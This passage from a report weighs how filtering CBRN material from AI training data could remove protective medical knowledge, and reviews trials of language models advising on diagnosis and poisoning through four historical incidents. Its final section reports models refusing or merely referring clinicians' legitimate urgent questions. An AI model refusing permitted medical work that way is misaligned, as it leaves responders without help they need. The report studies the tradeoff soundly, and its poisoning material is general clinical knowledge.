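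Training removed material back into a model takes little computing, which could also help legitimate users. Rathi and Radford suggest that a company could offer the public a filtered model and give trusted users a version with that material restored. A poison centre could then get the missing knowledge without pasting documents into every prompt, if the company thought the extra version was worth maintaining.

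### What developers disclose

O'Brien and colleagues report that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all mentioned filtering harmful content from training data, but that none had given precise details by 2025. Rathi and Radford cite a 2025 Anthropic experiment as evidence that removing whole documents can suppress CBRN-related abilities, but such an experiment does not show what a company filtered from the training data of the models it sells.

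The developers of some biological models have been more specific about what they excluded. Maiwald and colleagues report that the training data for Evo 2, which works with genomes, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include people, animals and plants. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, excluded a large set of viral proteins. Such categories are easier to describe than "dangerous text about chemicals". To find out whether a commercial chatbot's training text still included decontamination guides, a hospital would have to ask the company or test the chatbot.

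### What the tests leave unmeasured

None of these studies separately measures whether a model can recognise a poisoning, treat it, decontaminate a patient or identify a radiation injury. O'Brien and colleagues tested hazardous biology and general knowledge, but their general tests averaged medical subjects, such as clinical knowledge, into a score covering dozens of subjects. When they checked harmless biology separately, they left out virology and medical genetics because these overlap with the hazardous questions. That was sensible if the aim was to measure unrelated knowledge, but it meant that they did not check some of the harmless knowledge most at risk from filtering.

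Rathi and Radford used large medical exams, as did Glarou and Jaggi. These exams probably contain some questions on poisoning, but both pairs published only overall scores, and the exams measured what the filter was supposed to remove. Maiwald and colleagues tested predictions about proteins, which are very different from the questions a doctor would ask.

None of the filters targeted chemical weapons or radioactive materials. Of the four incidents, only the anthrax letters involved the kind of agent that O'Brien and colleagues wanted to keep their models from learning about. To apply their results to Tokyo, London and Salisbury, we have to assume that a chemical or radiological filter would behave much like a biological one. It might not, because textbooks that cover chemical and radiological agents also cover insecticides, cancer treatment and industrial accidents, so weapons-related passages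 might be easier or harder to separate than in biology.

The models were also small by today's standards. Rathi and Radford found that filtering had a greater effect as model size increased, but they warn that models much larger than those they tested might learn from the few passages a filter misses. That would weaken the safeguard, though it might also preserve some of the protective knowledge.

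### A worked example of collateral loss

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a filter screens 2,000 documents on how to respond to poisonings, outbreaks and radiation accidents. It wrongly flags 20% of them, so it removes 400 and leaves 1,600. How much a responder loses depends on which 400 documents it removes.

Suppose first that the filter wrongly removes 20% of the documents at random. If 1,000 of them mention a common sign of poisoning, about 800 will survive. If only five describe an unusual decontamination procedure, about four will survive. The chance of losing all five is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, so random mistakes would rarely delete a fact completely.

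But a filter's mistakes are concentrated among documents that resemble hazardous ones, and specialist guides to dangerous agents resemble them most. Suppose 400 of the 2,000 documents are specialist guides, and the filter flags 80% of these but only 5% of the other 1,600. It still removes 400 documents, 320 specialist and 80 general.

| Invented example | Documents before filtering | Left after random mistakes | Left after mistakes mostly in specialist guides |
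|---|---|---|---|
| Common sign | 900 general, 100 specialist | About 800 | About 875 |
| Unusual procedure | 5 specialist | About 4 | About 1 |

The common sign now does slightly better than before, while the unusual procedure has a 33% chance of disappearing. The real risk would probably be higher, because the calculation treats each document's removal as independent, and five guides to the same procedure are likely to share the words that trigger the filter. A model may also be unable to learn the procedure from a single surviving guide.

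The research partly supports this account. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, learned some French from phrases scattered through English documents. They also argue that large enough models can learn the knowledge worth keeping from the text that remains after aggressive filtering. The protein models, however, could not make up for a missing viral family. None of the studies counted how many documents mentioned a particular fact and then tested whether the model could still recall it.

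### Which of the missing knowledge might survive

A filter would probably leave in descriptions of the narrowed pupils, drooling and twitching muscles seen in Tokyo, because these symptoms also appear in texts on insecticide poisoning. It would probably also leave in the advice to undress contaminated patients and let in fresh air, which applies to many chemicals. It is more likely to remove evidence about using pralidoxime in people poisoned with sarin, because that evidence appears in few reports and almost all of them must name the nerve agent.

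Filtering can remove knowledge even when many documents contain it. Many texts describe the symptoms and treatment of anthrax, for example, but a biological filter could flag most of them. The finding that sealed letters could endanger postal workers is even more likely to be lost. Officials learned it too late in 2001, and it now appears in investigations of the attack, which a filter may have difficulty distinguishing from text that would interest an attacker.

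Litvinenko's doctors needed to know the signs of radiation sickness, which texts on cancer treatment cover, and the limits of a Geiger counter, which physics textbooks cover. Only a very crude filter would remove both kinds of text. Descriptions of polonium poisoning in patients are rare and would be easier to filter out, but a model trained without them could still suggest sending urine to a specialist laboratory.

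In Salisbury and Amesbury, the most useful advice was how to tell nerve agent poisoning from an opioid overdose. Many texts describe each condition, but few compare them, and most that do probably discuss the 2018 poisonings or chemical weapons. A filtered model might be able to list the signs of both and still fail to suggest comparing them. How easily the nerve agent passes between surfaces is also specialised knowledge. The paramedics at Rowley's flat doubted that it was an overdose, but no training text could have given the hospital that information.

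These are guesses based on how widely each piece of knowledge is likely to appear. A developer could check them by counting the relevant documents before and after filtering.

### Whether protective text can be kept

Careful filtering can probably preserve most protective knowledge. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, general scores barely fell even though the filters were crude, and token filters can keep the useful parts of a mixed document. Filtering out a narrower set of data may also achieve much of the benefit. In one comparison by Maiwald and colleagues, removing only proteins from viruses that infect people took out 0.11% of the data. This had more than 60% of the effect of removing all viral proteins and their close relatives, which took out 4.8%. A developer could also exempt guides from poison centres and health agencies by name.

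Protective and hazardous text are often hard to separate because they cover the same subject. The task is easier with viral proteins, which are labelled in a database, or with medicine and biology, which are different subjects even where they overlap. A guide to treating nerve agent poisoning and a paper on the agent's effects share most of their vocabulary and many of their facts. An explanation of how contamination spreads may help both a police officer trying to avoid it and an attacker trying to cause it, so even a perfect classifier could not put that passage into only one category. Rathi and Radford call filtering "a blunt instrument" and say it is hard to get right for dual-use information, but they still consider it safer than relying on the safeguards that developers add after pretraining.

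Each side is probably right about a different kind of knowledge. General signs and treatments also appear in text unrelated to weapons, so a reasonably careful filter should leave enough of them. Detailed knowledge about a particular agent, especially how it spreads, is much harder to separate from hazardous information. Exempting trusted guides from the filter would help only if developers were willing to keep the hazardous details some of them contain.

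Part of the disagreement would be easy to test. O'Brien and colleagues have released their filtered and unfiltered models, so somebody could ask both how to recognise anthrax, treat it and protect staff. These models are weak, and even the unfiltered one may answer incorrectly. A convincing test would need larger models and, for the other three incidents, a filter aimed at chemical or radiological text.

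## Trials of AI advice in diagnosis and poisoning

A filter hurts responders only if an unfiltered model would have helped them. Researchers have run randomised trials in which doctors or members of the public used a language model to diagnose an illness or judge how urgent it was. Toxicologists have also tested models on poisoning cases. The models often did well on their own, but the people using them improved less, and in several trials they did not improve at all.

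### Suggesting a poison and looking one up

A paramedic might describe to a model a man who is unconscious and sweating heavily, with pinpoint pupils. The most likely cause is an opioid overdose, but a useful model would also list insecticides and nerve agents, which would help the paramedic recognise a rarer poisoning. If the paramedic already suspects sarin and asks how to treat it, the model only replaces a handbook, as poison centres and databases such as TOXBASE already do. In the four incidents, the longest delays came before anyone had asked the right question, so responders would have gained more from a model that suggested a rare diagnosis unprompted than from one that helped only after they had named the agent.

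Models have also given poor advice on chemical emergencies when working from memory. *ChEmREF* (Surana, Ye and Swayamdipta, 2025) gave six models the formula or systematic name of a hazardous chemical and asked for advice on matters such as first aid and public safety. Another model marked the answers against the official US guidebook for emergency crews. The best of the six, GPT-4o, scored 52.7%. Where the guidebook gave a figure, such as an evacuation distance, the models supplied the right kind of figure only 20% of the time. Newer models have since replaced all six. The six were also tested without access to the guidebook, and consulting it would probably have prevented many of their mistakes.

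### Doctors with and without a model

In a trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors worked through complex written cases with their usual reference sources, and some could also use GPT-4. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports a median score of 76% for the doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for the others. The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so it could apparently have helped the doctors more than it did. They may have asked poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test these explanations.

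GPT-4 is now an old model, and a newer one would probably score higher working alone, but this would not help if doctors ignored its advice. People in the incidents dismissed correct suggestions. The consultant at Barnet thought Marina Litvinenko's fear of poisoning was probably wrong, and the police in Amesbury overrode the paramedics.

In an experiment with radiology cases, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* found that physicians who saw a model's list of possible diagnoses were 2.5 percentage points more accurate than those without advice, a difference that chance could explain. Such a list could include a rare poison, but a doctor would still have to pick it out.

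Other trials were more encouraging. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a later trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' performance on patient care tasks. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports that general cardiologists made fewer errors with help from AMIE, a medical AI model. The cardiologists also judged that 6.5% of AMIE's responses contained clinically significant hallucinations (invented statements), though they often described these as mild and usually noticed them.

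Doctors do not always notice when a model is wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians who assess skin conditions each worked through 16 cases, making 736 pairs of decisions in total. The researchers had not told them that the model's answers, and the sources it cited, were wrong in some cases. The model made the physicians more accurate overall, but they also relied on it when it was wrong. Cardiologists checking a model's answers about cardiology are better placed to notice errors than an emergency doctor who asks about a nerve agent and has never treated anyone poisoned by one.

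*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* tested a model during ordinary care at 16 clinics in Kenya, whereas the studies above used selected or written cases. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who diagnose and treat patients but are not doctors, to use electronic records with or without the model's help. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Within 14 days, treatment had failed in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the model and 2.0% of the others. After statistical adjustment, the result slightly favoured the model, but the difference was not significant. The researchers found no sign that the model had harmed anyone.

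The Kenyan trial is the best evidence on patient outcomes, but it could not show whether a model would detect a rare poisoning, because its nearly ten thousand patients may not have included one. A trial large enough to include several nerve agent patients is impossible. Researchers could instead hide a few such cases among many written descriptions of overdoses and test whether doctors with a model find more of them than doctors without one.

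### Members of the public

Patients and their families often have to decide whether to seek help before any clinician sees them. Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, asked 600 people without medical training to read a description of symptoms and choose between emergency care, an ordinary doctor's appointment and looking after themselves. Half then saw advice from ChatGPT and half from Ada, an app that assesses symptoms. The share who chose correctly barely changed with ChatGPT, from 54.8% to 54.2%, but rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada.

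The ChatGPT result dates from March 2024, and participants saw a reply the researchers had obtained beforehand, so they could not ask follow-up questions. The model might have been able to help them if they had. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025), a review of 19 studies, found that models chose the right level of care 57.8% to 76.0% of the time, compared with 47.3% to 62.4% for lay people.

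More recently, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer version of the chatbot, on 60 cases, varying the circumstances of each in 16 ways, according to Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026). The chatbot recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies, even though its explanation sometimes mentioned the warning signs. It did recognise classic emergencies such as strokes. Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) reports that the chatbot was much more likely to recommend less urgent care when the symptoms were played down.

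This weakness would have mattered in 2006 if Marina Litvinenko had asked a chatbot for advice after the ambulance crew left, because she would naturally have mentioned that they thought her husband had a bug.

### Tests on poisoning cases

Tests of AI in toxicology vary in how closely they resemble the problem a responder faces. In *Toxicology questions in Spanish medical licensing exams (MIR)*, Nogué-Xarau, Ríos-Guillermo and Amigó-Tadin (2026) gave chatbots and toxicologists the same exam questions. In *Comparative Accuracy of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Complex Toxic Exposures*, Brown, Schwab and colleagues (2026) tested models on written descriptions of patients. In *Performance of GPT-4o in the management of toxicological exposures*, Özer, Bulbul and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o with doctors training in emergency medicine.

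Two studies used real patients' records. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) had models write the notes that a senior doctor makes after first reviewing a poisoned patient. *Learning Diagnostic Reasoning for Decision Support in Toxicology* (Oberländer, Bani-Harouni and colleagues, 2026) had models work out which drugs a patient had taken.

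| Study | Test | Model | Model's result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nogué-Xarau and colleagues | 44 exam questions | Seven chatbots | Median of 41 correct | Toxicologists, median of 32 |
| Brown and colleagues | 25 complex or rare cases | Seven, including Gemini and DeepSeek | 88% to 96% diagnosed correctly | None |
| Özer and colleagues | 30 scenarios, agreement with a toxicologist on antidotes (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) | GPT-4o | 0.71 | 14 senior trainees 0.70, 16 junior trainees 0.45 |
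| Zhu and colleagues | Notes on 256 hospital patients | GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.3 and 2.6 errors per record | Doctors, 1.4 |
| Oberländer and colleagues | Drugs taken by 25 hospital patients | Small model trained on similar cases | Found 62% | One toxicologist, 36% |

The exam result probably overstates the models' ability, because the questions came from 2019 to 2023 and the answers may have been in the training data. Brown and colleagues chose difficult cases, so their test was demanding but left out the main difficulty in Salisbury, where an unusual poisoning looked like the overdoses that staff saw all the time. *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* has the same limitation, because it used 67 difficult gastrointestinal cases. The best model's lists of possible diagnoses included 76.1% of the correct ones, compared with 45.5%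 for specialists who could search for information. All seven models in that study are now out of date.

GPT-4o, also an old model, gave antidote advice about as good as a senior trainee's. Junior trainees did considerably worse, so they might benefit most from a model if they followed its advice when it was right.

Zhu and colleagues gave the models notes that two other doctors had written, so the models mostly had to organise a diagnosis that someone else had made. The models still left out more information than the senior doctors did, and GPT-5.1 sometimes listed the correct diagnosis only as an alternative. Zhu and colleagues also report that the models produced significantly more records with potentially serious errors, with eight from DeepSeek and five from GPT-5.1 against two from doctors. Numbers this small could easily differ by chance, and a standard test does not reproduce the significance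 they claim.

Oberländer and colleagues came closest to testing whether AI can identify an unknown poison. They gave models each patient's vital signs, symptoms and an account of what had happened, and checked the answers against laboratory tests of which drugs the patient had taken. Six general and medical models did only about as well as relying on the patient's own report. Training one of them on other patients from the same Munich hospital improved it substantially. But it could choose only from 14 kinds of drug, which did not include insecticides or nerve agents, so it could not have suggested the right poison in Salisbury.

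No published trial appears to have tested whether a language model helps clinicians recognise or treat nerve agent poisoning, anthrax or radiation sickness. Researchers have begun testing models without clinicians on written cases of anthrax mixed with similar illnesses. The nearest test for nerve agents is *ChatGPT in Clinical Toxicology* (Abdel-Messih and Kamel Boulos, 2023), which asked an early version of ChatGPT about one typical case of organophosphate poisoning and found its answers good. The models tested by Surana and colleagues answered an average of only 46.5% of questions correctly in exams on CBRN and chemical safety, but these exams came from a public quiz website and did not involve patients.

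Comparisons with poison centres have mostly covered everyday accidents. *How Well do Online Triage Systems Agree with a Poison Control* (Chary, Reid and Litovitz, 2026) compared two online advice tools with a poison centre on 800 low-risk exposures. Such cases make up much of a centre's work, so they are a sensible place to start, but they cannot show how a tool would handle a rare and dangerous poison.

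### False alarms

In the 25 cases where Oberländer and colleagues compared their model with a toxicologist, the model found 19 drugs that the toxicologist missed, and the toxicologist found three that the model missed. The model also produced more false positives, as more sensitive methods usually do. It wrongly reported a drug 15 times when the toxicologist had correctly ruled it out, while the toxicologist wrongly reported a drug six times when the model had correctly ruled it out.

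False alarms matter much more when the poison is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ambulance service attends 100,000 apparent overdoses and one patient has nerve agent poisoning. A model that recognises this patient and wrongly suspects a nerve agent in only 1% of the others will raise about 1,000 false alarms, so a crew that receives a warning can be almost certain it is false. After a few months, most crews would presumably stop paying attention to the warnings.

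The model could prompt for more signs before raising the alarm. If only 2% of those 1,000 patients were also drenched in sweat and drooling, and the model had not already used these signs, checking for them would reduce the false alarms to about 20. *Introduction to Treating Patients Exposed to Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear (CBRN)*, a military medical course, teaches a similar check of consciousness, breathing, eyes, secretions and skin. A paramedic can do this in moments without a laboratory.

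The acceptable number of false alarms also depends on how people respond to them. A crew can easily put on better gloves and open a window, so asking them to do so may be worthwhile even on weak evidence, but closing an emergency department could harm other patients. A model's output would therefore be more useful as a prompt to look at the patient again than as an announcement of an attack.

A model that wrongly reassures people, as the Geiger counter did at Barnet, could do more damage. ChatGPT Health's mistakes were often of this kind. In the skin study, doctors sometimes followed wrong advice even when the model cited sources.

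### What a model could have added in each incident

The incidents can't be rerun, so what follows is a thought experiment about a capable modern model trained on the public text of the time, without any filter, and able to search recent news. Without search, the model would not have known about events after its training, which in Amesbury might have included the attack in Salisbury.

The first wrong diagnosis in Tokyo was an explosion. At 8:25 Ishimatsu could have told a model only that three people had walked in with painful eyes, and it would probably have suggested an eye irritant. By about 9:00 he could have added breathlessness, narrowed pupils and a crowd of sick people outside a station. The medical literature of 1995 described organophosphate pesticide poisoning, so a model could have suggested atropine perhaps an hour before the doctors gave it. It could also have advised staff to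 remove patients' coats and move the patients out of the windowless chapel, which would probably have helped more than earlier atropine. Doctors would still have needed a laboratory to confirm sarin, and new research to find out how well pralidoxime worked in people poisoned with it.

A model used as a handbook could have made things worse in Tokyo. The fire department wrongly identified the chemical as acetonitrile, so a doctor who asked the model how to treat acetonitrile poisoning might have received accurate advice about the wrong poison.

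In the anthrax attacks, doctors first mistook skin infections for more ordinary conditions. A doctor could have told a model that a patient with an unexplained sore had handled a letter containing powder. Textbooks described cutaneous anthrax, and the Postal Service had issued guidance on anthrax in the mail in 1999, so the model might well have suggested a laboratory test. The test could have alerted investigators before the photo editor in Florida fell ill. However, if a doctor had asked whether postal workers at Brentwood were in danger, a model would probably have repeated the official view that sealed letters were safe. Correcting that view would have required new evidence or research that health officials had not seen.

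A model would probably have given the same diagnosis of gastroenteritis on 3 November, because nothing Litvinenko could have reported by then pointed clearly to anything else. By the second week, Barnet's doctors could have entered that he had started with vomiting and diarrhoea and was now losing hair and blood cells. Textbooks on radiation sickness would have supported the suspicion his haematologist reached on his own. A model could have added more on 15 November if somebody had asked whether a negative Geiger reading ruled out radiation. Physics textbooks explained why it did not. The hospital would still have needed a specialist laboratory to find the polonium, and Litvinenko would almost certainly still have died.

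A paramedic at the bench in Salisbury could have told an AI model that two people had collapsed together with pinpoint pupils and trouble breathing, and that one was having seizures. Overdose would still have been a reasonable first answer, but public text in 2018 described nerve agents well enough for the model's answer to include them, with questions about sweating and saliva. That evening the doctors could have added who Skripal was and that naloxone had failed. The hospital would still have needed enzyme tests to support the diagnosis and Porton Down to identify the agent. Information on how easily this poison passed from a glove or a torch was probably not public, so a model could not have given it to the officers who entered the house.

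By the end of June, public text also covered the attack on the Skripals. *Novichok agents*, a toxicology article from that month, stressed the importance of recognising the cholinergic toxidrome and credited the Skripals' survival to their clinicians' "astute diagnostic skills". That praise overlooks the fact that the first diagnosis was an overdose. The Amesbury paramedics did not need such an article, because they already suspected a nerve agent. If Russell had described Rowley to a model as a known drug user, it might have accepted the overdose diagnosis as he did. It could have helped by asking what the ambulance crew had seen and which drugs they had given. A doctor would have had to put those questions to the crew, because only they could have answered.

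In these imagined cases, a model often helps most by asking questions. The trials above give little basis for predicting that this would happen in practice. They tested whether models could answer well-prepared cases much more often than whether a tired doctor would think to consult one, or would change course after reading the reply.

### When a model refuses or refers the user elsewhere

A model may be able to answer a question correctly and still refuse to. Most toxicology tests measured the quality of models' answers, not how often safeguards would block a clinician's question. *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* shows that researchers expected some refusals even with gastrointestinal cases. They resubmitted a question up to two more times if a model declined to answer, which a doctor treating a patient in cardiac arrest would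 probably not do.

Rutgers' *Even AI Knows Its Limits* describes a pregnant woman who accidentally took her husband's antidepressant and asked an AI platform what to do. The platform referred her to the poison centre without giving treatment advice, and within minutes she was talking to a specialist. No safeguard had mistaken her for an attacker, and the referral was good advice as long as someone was free to answer the phone. In Tokyo, where the poison centre's lines were busy for hours, a hospital would have needed more than a referral from the model.

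The filtering studies propose ways to give trusted users the missing information, but barely cover how an ambulance crew would prove its identity at the roadside. Individual accounts would be awkward because so many different people responded in the four incidents, including an off-duty consultant and a police constable. Access through a hospital or ambulance service would work better, but the organisation would have to arrange it before any patients arrived, and few would think to do so for a poison they had never seen.
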